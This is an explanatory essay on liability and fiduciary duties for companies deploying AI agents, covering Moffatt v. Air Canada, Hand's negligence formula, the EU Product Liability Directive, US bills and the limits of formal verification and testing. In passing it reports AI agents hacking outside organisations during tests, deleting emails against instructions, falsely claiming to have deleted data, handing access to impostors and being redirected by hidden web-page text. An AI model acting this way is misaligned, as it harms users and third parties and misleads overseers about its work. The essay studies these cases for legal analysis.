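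Marks criticizes the theory for not examining when a relationship becomes fiduciary. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, question the premise that AI agents lack intentions. Based on experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed new strategies, they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. Whether an AI agent has intentions matters little to a duty of care, because a company can be careless either way.

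A more important problem is that there may be nobody to sue. Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that corporations and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes acts with no identifiable human responsible. Objective standards are useful only once someone has traced the agent to a person or company.

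### An airline's chatbot

That was easy in the Air Canada case, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

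In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that a business owes its customers reasonable care to ensure that what it tells them is accurate, and that Air Canada had not taken that care. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

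The tribunal found Air Canada liable without anyone inspecting its chatbot. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer and a page from the airline's website were enough, because they contradicted each other. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of the chatbot, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all.

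The case supports the view that a court can ignore how a system works, but it was an easy case because the airline had published the correct answer and offered no evidence of any precautions. If the airline had shown that it tested the chatbot on 10,000 fare questions and found one error, the tribunal would have had to decide how much testing is enough.

### When a precaution is due

The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

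*B* < *P* × *L*.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* should be the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves.

Suppose a deployer could automatically check each order before its AI shopping agent pays. The check costs $0.02 per purchase and cuts wrong purchases from 0.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and each wrong purchase loses the user $40. The check prevents (0.005 − 0.002) × $40 = $0.12 of expected loss per purchase, six times its cost. Omitting it is therefore negligent. Over a million purchases, omitting the check would save the deployer $20,000 and cost its users an extra $120,000.

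The same formula limits the duty. If a second check cost $0.05 per purchase and cut wrong purchases from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would prevent only $0.04 of expected loss per purchase, and the deployer could leave it out. Users would still make 2,000 wrong purchases per million, and under a negligence rule they would bear the $80,000 loss.

The two percentages in this calculation have to be measured by running the AI agent with and without the check, on purchases that resemble real ones, and counting the errors. Nobody needs to know why the agent picks wrong items. With 1,000 purchases in each condition, the expected result is five errors without the check and two with it, a difference that could easily be luck. With 10,000 in each, the expected counts are 50 and 20, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

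A duty of care therefore also relies on technical evidence, in this case behavioural testing. That evidence can be weaker than verification before use would require, because an approximate error rate can show that a cheap check was worth having even if it doesn't establish that the system will stay within stated limits. In practice, judges and juries seldom calculate whether a precaution was worth its cost. They often look at what comparable companies do, which helps little while AI agents have no settled standard of care.

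### Strict liability and the scale of use

Under strict liability, the court does not need to make this inquiry. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, however careful the owner was. A strictly liable deployer would pay $40 for every wrong purchase, whether or not it used the check. It would then have a reason to do Hand's calculation itself, using data that a court might struggle to obtain.

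The table shows the expected amounts per purchase if every user who loses money claims it back and a negligent deployer pays for all wrong purchases, including those the check would have missed.

| Rule | Deployer's cost without the check | Deployer's cost with the check | Loss that users bear with the check in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0.02 | $0.08 |
| Negligence | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0.08 |
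| Strict liability | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0 |

Under either form of liability, the deployer saves money by installing the check, so both rules lead to the same level of care if courts measure the risks correctly. They differ in how much they encourage companies to use the system. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that under negligence, companies tend to do too much of a risky activity, because a careful company does not pay for the harm that still occurs.

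Suppose a purchase by the AI agent creates $0.05 of value, all of it for the deployer, before counting the check and any errors. Under negligence, the deployer earns $0.03 after paying for the check, so it wants to handle as many purchases as it can. But users lose an average of $0.08 per purchase, which leaves the two sides together $0.05 worse off. Under strict liability, the deployer would bear that $0.05 loss and would stop handling purchases.

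Users who knew the error rate could solve this problem by avoiding the service or demanding a lower price, but outsiders can do neither. The argument about scale is therefore strongest for harm to outsiders, such as a business hacked by someone else's AI agent.

Ayres and Balkin want companies to bear the costs of the risks they impose, including those that come from "their choices to use AI in the first place". This seems to favour strict liability, since a court applying negligence looks at the precautions a company took and rarely asks whether it should have used the system at all. But they leave the choice between the two rules open, and for defamation they prefer negligence because it can adapt to new technology without deterring useful innovation.

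There are other reasons to hesitate. If users always get their $40 back, they have less reason to write careful instructions, unless the law reduces compensation when they are at fault. A company may also abandon a useful service if it pays for all the harm while others get most of the benefit. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last two effects are plausible, because someone who gives a model away earns nothing from it to cover the damage, and a developer liable for what its customers do with a model may prefer to run the service itself.

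Strict liability also gives the right incentive only if enough people claim. In the example, if fewer than one in six users who lost $40 asked for it back, the deployer would save money by leaving out the check. No liability rule can make a company pay more than its assets, even if the harm is greater. Strict liability doesn't remove the need for measurement either, because the company needs to know its error rate to set prices, and an insurer would need it too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers use test scores to set premiums.

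American courts already impose strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for adding advanced AI to this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it creates for digital infrastructure. Porcaro wrote this after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents reportedly took fairly harmless data, the answers to a test of hacking ability, but Reuters reported that OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible.

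The doctrine does not fit AI agents well. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law on civil wrongs, limits it to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Copying files is not physical harm, and companies are turning AI agents into ordinary consumer products. Courts would have to extend the doctrine, or legislators would have to write a new rule.

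### The European Union's product rules

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own name, will be liable for damage caused by a defect even if the company was not careless, and cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

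This rule is less strict than the one for tigers, because an injured person must normally prove a defect as well as the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. The court must still examine the product, but not the company's conduct.

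The directive makes this proof easier. Suppose an AI agent asked to tidy a laptop deletes ten years of family photographs, and the owner cannot show what went wrong inside the model. Once the owner shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's trace. The court must presume that the software was defective if the company fails to comply, or if the owner shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If there is a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

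Another presumption suits AI especially well because it applies when technical complexity makes a defect, or its role in causing the harm, excessively difficult to prove. The owner then need only show that the defect or causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. The company can rebut all these presumptions, but will probably need test results and good records to do so. The directive therefore reduces how much an injured person must know about the system and gives the company more reason to produce technical evidence.

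A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. AI companies might argue that this defense covers a fault hidden among billions of parameters. The outcome may depend on whether discovering a defect requires finding its cause, since testing can reveal that an AI agent deletes the wrong files once in 10,000 tasks even if nobody can find out why.

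Member states may remove this defence. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. Reed Smith also found that Finland and Sweden had proposed wording for the presumption about excessive difficulty that is less demanding and might conflict with the directive. Less than four months before the 9 December 2026 deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law. Twelve other states had drafts, and five had made no known progress.

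The directive compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data, but not for purely financial losses. The owner of the photographs could claim, but the user who paid $450 instead of $425 and those who lost $40 on a wrong purchase could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) links this gap to a warning from JPMorgan Chase on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the resulting losses. Such customers would have to rely on contract law or other national rules, which the directive leaves in place.

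### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped with some of these claims. It would have covered claims based on fault and arising outside a contract. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence that claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under specific conditions. Because it would have worked through national law, it could have eased claims for financial loss wherever national law allowed them.

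The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The announcement came after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The formal notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared on 6 October 2025.

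A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants it to cover testing and developing AI as well as selling it. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. That answer is incomplete because the AI Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines but does not itself compensate people harmed by AI systems.

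The Product Liability Directive may not cover damage that a model causes during a company's internal tests, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had accessed outside organisations during tests.

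### American courts and bills

The United States has no comparable statute, and its courts have been slower to treat software as a product. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that US courts usually class standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability. This is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the design was defective.

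In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* became the first in the United States to find Tesla liable for a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. A car is a product regardless of its software, so the Character.AI ruling is the more useful precedent for someone harmed by a chatbot or a shopping agent.

Some legislators want to impose this liability by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a narrower bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A California law, in force since January 2026, already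 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, an argument close to the one Air Canada made.

Even some potential defendants accept that more liability may come. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the government would not serve as a "liability shield" for the companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). If the present administration holds to that, it is unlikely to grant them immunity.

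Courts may have to decide who is liable for the actions of autonomous AI before Congress does. In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. In a negligence case, a third party whose computers were hacked by an AI agent could ask how the company contained and monitored its agents. If the company took nearly a week to learn that it was responsible, as Reuters reported of OpenAI, the delay would be evidence of poor monitoring that a court could consider without examining the model.

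## The case that these duties do not fit AI systems

Courts developed fiduciary duties and duties of care for people, and for organisations that act through people. Cheong and colleagues argue that an agent's duties under American law do not transfer unchanged to AI agents. Several companies jointly shape an AI agent, so none of them is clearly the user's loyal agent. AI agents lack abilities the duties assume, and liability cannot deter software, which has nothing to lose. These arguments concern what an agent owes its principal, so they apply less to the care that companies owe strangers.

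### Several companies behind one AI agent

Under agency law, the principal is supposed to control the agent, but Cheong and colleagues point out that control over an AI system is spread across several parties, and that the user has no contract with most of the companies involved. In the $450 purchase, the developer's training gives the model its general habits. Another company may host the model and filter its inputs and outputs. The deployer connects it to shops and payment services and writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user never sees. The user adds one sentence about an item for less than $500. Outsiders can also interfere, because text hidden in a web page can redirect a model that reads it, which gives a seller a more direct influence than bribing a human buyer would.

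The companies' instructions usually outrank the user's. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules for its models set this order in February 2025. The order isn't necessarily disloyal to the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer asks a shop's AI assistant about a competitor's product, and it offers to describe the shop's own. A human sales assistant might do the same, because they work for the seller. It would be disloyal only if the customer had hired the assistant to shop around.

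An earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, sorts such cases by who acts for whom. Someone who books a flight through an airline's AI agent is the other party to the deal, not the principal. Someone who asks a chatbot to look up fares has no agent, because the chatbot does nothing that affects a third party. But if an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, uses AI agents to pitch a novelist's work to hundreds of publishers, the novelist's agent may be LitAI itself. The paper concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for the company providing the service to be the agent and take full responsibility for what its AI agents do.

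That conclusion considerably weakens the objection. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that human agency often involves firms and intermediaries too, and the law handles this by treating each link as a separate relationship between principal and agent. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and several principals may share one agent. A deployer that undertook to shop for the user could similarly be responsible to the user for the $450 purchase, however many suppliers it relied on. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which favours designing conversational AI systems as fiduciaries, describes fiduciary relationships as inherently unequal in expertise and power. On that view, the user's inability to see the layers is a reason to impose the duty.

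The objection is strongest when the deployer doesn't know about the conflict of interest. Suppose a developer secretly takes money from a chain of shops and trains its model to prefer them. The deployer earned no commission. The developer profited, but it sold the deployer a component and never agreed to act for the user. The user has overpaid because of the conflict, yet a court applying agency law may find no disloyal agent. Lange's theory would cover a developer that invited users' reliance, but not one that stayed in the background, unless a statute covered it too, as Genasci Smith and colleagues propose.

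### What each duty takes for granted

An agent has to know what matters to a principal before it can disclose it. Cheong and colleagues collect evidence that AI agents often report inaccurately on themselves. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that the position of the correct option in earlier examples influenced a model's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned this. Shapira and colleagues (2026) observed an AI agent that claimed to have deleted certain names. It had removed them from its memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Costs are also hard to disclose in advance. Bai and colleagues (2026) found that the same model could use up to 30 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, on one run of a coding task as on another run of the same task.

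An obedient agent must be able to tell its principal from a stranger. A model processes the user's message and the text of a web page in the same way, and cannot reliably check who wrote either. In Shapira and colleagues' study, one AI agent gave administrator access to someone who had copied the owner's display name in a new channel. Another disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after a stranger presented the request as urgent.

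To decide whether someone breached a duty of care, a court needs a baseline for acceptable conduct. It can compare a surgeon with other competent surgeons because licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and insurers have built up a shared idea of competence over decades. Benchmarks for AI agents rank models but do not establish which errors are acceptable. Cheong and colleagues add that the same AI agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next.

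Moving the duties to a company eases these problems but does not remove them. The company can disclose a commission without relying on the model's self-knowledge, because its own staff negotiated the commission. It can check its storage before telling a user that data is gone, and ask for a password before letting anyone give its AI agent orders. But it still cannot reliably report why the model preferred the $450 offer, or guarantee that a seller's web page will not redirect the AI agent after the user has logged in. The company therefore could not keep a promise of full disclosure and obedience.

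However, that might be a reason to hold the company liable rather than excuse it. Honest effort is no defence under an objective standard of care. If AI agents cannot meet the duties on some tasks, a company can limit them to other tasks or pay for the failures. The evidence of failure will also become outdated, and Cheong and colleagues concede that it may look different within a year.

The baseline is missing partly because one takes time to develop, and courts have had to judge new trades before any profession existed to guide them. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for a user, begins to build a baseline by turning five duties into events that an examiner can look for in a log. For example, the agent must ask before exceeding its authority and must not reveal the user's limit. But the agent meets the test's duty of loyalty if it never accepts terms worse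 than that limit, so the $450 purchase counts as loyal. The test reports any saving below the limit separately. A baseline built from what is easy to check may require much less than the law does.

### Nothing to lose

Liability gives AI agents no reason to keep their duties, because they have no money, reputation or liberty to lose. A developer can train a model with negative scores, but Desai and Riedl warn against confusing those with penalties a person would fear.

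This objection defeats proposals to make software owe the duties, but most proposals bind companies, which have assets and reputations to lose. India's data protection law already binds companies this way for personal data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the law makes the deployer the fiduciary for all the personal data its AI agents process. The law covers how companies handle data, so it would not stop a deployer from steering a user's purchase.

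Cheong and colleagues reply that respondeat superior, the usual doctrine for shifting liability from a worker to an employer, fits AI agents badly. It makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. To decide what falls within that scope, courts ask whether the employee was pursuing a personal purpose, and they may treat drunkenness on duty as within the scope of a sailor's job but outside a truck driver's. AI agents do not get drunk or run personal errands, so the test gives courts little guidance.

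The law may not need that doctrine. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares a computer program to a typewriter or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody anticipated, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool. A company therefore could not disown its AI agent's act as outside the scope of the job, as it might with an employee's "frolic". The usual rules on negligence and defective products would still decide whether the company had to pay.

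### A label without a legal status

Adrian McCullagh, of the University of Queensland, objects on grounds of legal doctrine. The abstract of McCullagh's article *Silicon Agents*, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), calls "AI agent" a "functional and technological label". AI systems lack legal personality under the law of the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States, so they cannot assent to an agency relationship, take on fiduciary obligations, hold property or act as trustees.

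McCullagh's argument depends on legal personality rather than on how well AI systems perform. Even a perfectly reliable AI agent that always put its user first would not be an agent in law. The argument therefore cannot defeat a duty placed on a company, which does have legal personality. It also applies only in common-law countries. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that the whole debate relies on the common law and neglects civil-law, religious and customary systems.

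McCullagh's second argument, about hacked systems, also shows a gap in the company's duties. Suppose a criminal takes over an AI shopping agent, spends $5,000 of the user's money and disappears. According to McCullagh, a developer or deployer is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct contributed to the risk, for instance through poor security, and the criminal's intervention may make even that contribution hard to prove. A company that had been both loyal and careful would probably owe nothing, leaving the user to bear the loss. McCullagh therefore supports considering strict liability by statute, or compulsory insurance.

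### When loyalty to the user becomes dangerous

Some division of loyalty is desirable. An AI agent that served only its user would break into a rival's computers when told to. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) call such systems "AI henchmen". Cheong and colleagues warn that requiring undivided loyalty from AI agents could produce them, because it would mean overriding the companies' safety limits.

Fiduciary law has never required loyalty that extends to breaking the law. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent must follow the principal's *lawful* instructions, and one who refuses an unlawful instruction should tell the principal, so that the principal does not assume the work is under way. Riedl and Desai similarly want developers to train AI agents to be loyal except where the law forbids the action. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", which would refuse illegal orders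 even from its principal. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, they would treat AI agents as "legal actors" that have duties without being legal persons. These proposals assume that a model can recognise an illegal order, but Cheong and colleagues report that existing safety training is incomplete and that users can get round it.

Safety limits that go further than the law are a harder case. A developer might block detailed laboratory instructions for handling a dangerous virus even where providing them is legal. The rule about lawful instructions does not excuse that refusal. But agency requires the agent's consent, and an agent can agree to limited work. A lawyer who takes only tax cases is not disloyal for turning down a divorce. Similarly, a company that announces its safety limits beforehand narrows the job it has accepted. This argument does not justify a secret preference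 for sellers that pay commission, because the user never agreed to it.

Safety limits and commercial restrictions can be hard to separate in practice. One hidden system prompt may contain both, and a deployer could describe a commercial restriction as a safety rule, for instance by blocking purchases from "unverified" shops that pay no commission. Under Senator Warner's draft bill, which bans contractual limits on the duty, a court might have to decide whether a stated safety limit defined the task or unlawfully reduced the duty.

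### Preventing a breach by design

Desai and Riedl agree that software is not a legal agent, but they find agency law useful as a list of harms to avoid, and they ask which of those harms engineers can prevent. For example, a card limit stops an AI agent from completing a payment that exceeds it, whereas a human agent can overspend and be sued later.

Much of their argument rests on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed channels through which one program requests something from another. A request fails if it has the wrong form or lacks the right credentials. In one of their examples, a historian asks an AI agent to acquire works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs, reacting to each other, have raised the price of the cheapest copy of a rare book to $24 million. The AI agent places the order, the card company's system declines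 it because the price exceeds the historian's credit limit, and the shop reports that the purchase failed.

The table matches the mechanisms Desai and Riedl describe to the duties they support.

| Mechanism | Duty it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and banks check the user's credentials | Obedience: only authorised requests go through | An AI agent with valid credentials can still misuse them |
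| Spending and credit limits block larger payments | Obedience: the AI agent stays within its budget | A bad purchase below the limit goes through |
| Payment alerts inform the user, and chargebacks reverse a payment | Disclosure, and a remedy for careless purchases | The user has to notice the mistake |
| The AI agent asks for confirmation before an irreversible step | Obedience and care | Frequent requests defeat the purpose of delegating |
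| The AI agent explains its plan before acting | Disclosure and care | The explanation may not match the real cause of the choice |
| The company keeps logs | Disclosure after the event | Logs do not prevent the breach |

The $31.43 order of eggs shows how the layers can work together. It was far too small to trigger a credit limit, and OpenAI's confirmation step failed. But the card company notified the reporter, who could then have tried to cancel the order or dispute the charge.

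Shops can also refuse AI agents that cause too many returns, which gives deployers a reason to reduce errors. Shops may exclude agents for other reasons too. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent had concealed itself on Amazon's site. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing who is using its site, but it also has a competing shopping agent.

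These safeguards work best for purchases, where a bank or shop has to cooperate. They do much less when an AI agent controls the user's own computer. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, can execute any command the user could type. An OpenClaw agent belonging to a security researcher at Meta ignored instructions about archiving emails and deleted the emails, and no third party had to approve the deletion.

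Loyalty is the largest gap. The $450 purchase passes every automatic check, because the credentials are valid, the item is right and the price is below the limit. Even a request for confirmation would not help if it omitted the $425 offer. Desai and Riedl therefore want developers to add loyalty to their usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, along with disclosure to third parties that an AI agent is acting for someone. Training makes loyal behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, and the company doing the training may be the one earning the commission. Kolt suggests that translating the duty of loyalty for AI agents is, on some level, the unsolved AI alignment problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

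Riedl and Desai expect courts to treat companies that take such steps early more favourably. They cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year policing counterfeit goods and then won a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. This suggests that design and liability can reinforce each other. For loyalty in particular, companies have little commercial reason to build the safeguard without legal pressure.

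### What the critics propose instead

Cheong and colleagues still want AI companies to have duties, but they want legislators to divide responsibility along the supply chain, as existing statutes do. The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, broker-dealers and custodians. California's Talent Agencies Act licenses agents and bars them from sharing fees with employers, which prevents a conflict of interest. The EU's AI Act gives providers, deployers and distributors different obligations. After harm occurs, courts could apply strict liability to defined categories of damage and presume facts against the company that holds the evidence. Supporters of fiduciary duties and liability already propose much of this, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether courts can rely on agency law or legislators must write new rules.

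*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility so that each component answers for what it accepts from the one before it. In the purchase, the deployer's software accepted the model's recommendation and activated the payment, so the deployer would answer for that step. That would give the user an identifiable company to pursue, but the deployer would also pay for a bias the developer had trained into the model, unless it could recover the money from the developer.

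Cheong and colleagues also want records that outsiders can verify, because today's logs mostly serve engineers looking for bugs. One set of records would document who shaped the system at each stage. Another would let an auditor trace its behaviour from training to use and see where a company's instruction overrode the user's. Companies would also have to document conflicts between their own rules or incentives and the user's goals. If the deployer's system prompt favoured the $450 seller, that instruction would be recorded. A dishonest company might leave it out, so the records would need legal backing through documentation duties, certification and rules about how courts weigh them.

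Of these proposals, plainer disclosure is the one companies could adopt immediately. The word "agent" suggests someone who represents the user and answers for failures. Cheong and colleagues think builders should state clearly that their product is not a fiduciary, owes no duty of loyalty and is not accountable as a human agent would be. Financial advisers already disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers. A disclosure for AI products would be useful while no statute imposes a duty of loyalty. If courts accepted it as a defence, however, a company could market an AI agent as a personal shopper and then disclaim the loyalty that the description implies. Marks wants fiduciary law to stop this practice.

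## The case that technical verification must come first

Someone who reads a company's disclosure learns which duties it accepts, but not whether its AI agent meets them. People who would put technical verification first argue that if nobody can check for a breach, one like the $450 purchase leaves no visible mark, so nobody sues and the duty is unenforceable. They add that when a breach does come to light, it is usually because it hurt someone, and the duty then depends on money being able to repair the harm and on the company having enough of it.

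Heavy penalties can partly make up for rare detection. If a deployer earns $90 each time it steers a purchase and is caught once in 100 times, it loses money on steering only if the penalty for each detected purchase exceeds $9,000. But a court or regulator can set that penalty sensibly only if it knows roughly how many breaches go undetected, which requires some way of checking the system.

Under the strictest form of this view, an AI agent would stay off the market until someone had verified it. This amounts to a ban if current methods can't supply the evidence.

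### What machine-checked proofs cover

Formal verification of ordinary software became much faster in 2026. In October, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this work took a few weeks.

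The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source code by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. Claude wrote proofs of these statements for 239 test entry points, and the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, checked them.

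Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines. No person has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People therefore need to trust the checker and the statement it checked, but not Claude.

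During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

Each proof holds only within a model of the computer. The researchers assumed a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still contain other bugs. RISC-V is easier to model than x86, the more widely used design. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers the complete run of one x86 program under Linux, which Leip believes is the first of its kind. *Accountable partial understanding*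 (2026) treats such limits as the conditions that give a proof its meaning. A proof shows that a model of the system has a stated property under stated assumptions, and it is useful only if the deployed system matches that model.

### Why a user's interests are harder to specify

"The program does not crash" means much the same for every program, but "the AI agent serves its user" has no such general meaning. Even if engineers proved that the software running a language model never crashes, the model could still choose the $450 offer.

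The formula given earlier for the purchase, which required the lowest price whatever the commissions, does not fully solve this problem because it relies on a list of matching offers. The AI agent compiles that list by reading web pages and judging whether a refurbished item counts as a match or whether a seller is genuine. If the model leaves the $425 offer off the list, the software satisfies the formula and the user still overpays.

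Engineers can take part of the decision away from the model. A short ordinary program could receive the list without commission data and pick the lowest price, and engineers could feasibly prove that it does so. That proof would rule out steering at the final step. Nobody could prove in the same way that the model had read the pages fairly, because that would require an exact description of a fair reading.

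Even ordinary code often lacks a full specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about errors that break the implicit rules for how software should work. Automated tools rarely detect these errors because the program doesn't crash. Kleppmann expects that as proofs become automatic, the hard part will be specifying what people care about.

AI can also help write specifications, but this creates a new risk that the specification won't mean what the user intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translations from plain language into formal language usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. A translator might turn "spend less than $500" into a limit on the item's price and leave out delivery. A valid proof could then show that a plan meets the specification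 even though the plan costs the user $520.

The survey found only one approach in production use, runtime monitoring, in which a separate program checks each action before the AI agent takes it. Its guarantees cover one or a few steps at a time. In one study of AI agents that handle transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

Verification also has a theoretical limit that more computing power cannot remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any formal system that never proves anything false will be unable to certify some cases, even if they are safe, because they contain more information than the system can handle. Engineers can often avoid this problem by designing software simple enough to verify. That is harder with a trained model, because training rather than a programmer sets its parameters.

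Proofs are therefore most useful for the software around the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends them for the infrastructure that AI systems run on, partly because AI agents might try to exploit weaknesses in it, but says that proofs cannot remove every risk. A proven spending limit or logging program would be more dependable than an unproven one, but like the automatic checks described earlier, it would not show that the AI agent was loyal.

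### How many clean trials a low failure rate requires

Behavioural testing needs no complete specification, only someone who can tell success from failure in each trial. Its limits are statistical. Let *p* be the unknown probability that an AI agent fails at a task. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Testers commonly want 95 per cent confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

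(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this rule to an AI agent that handles a million tasks.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that this would allow in a million tasks |
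|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
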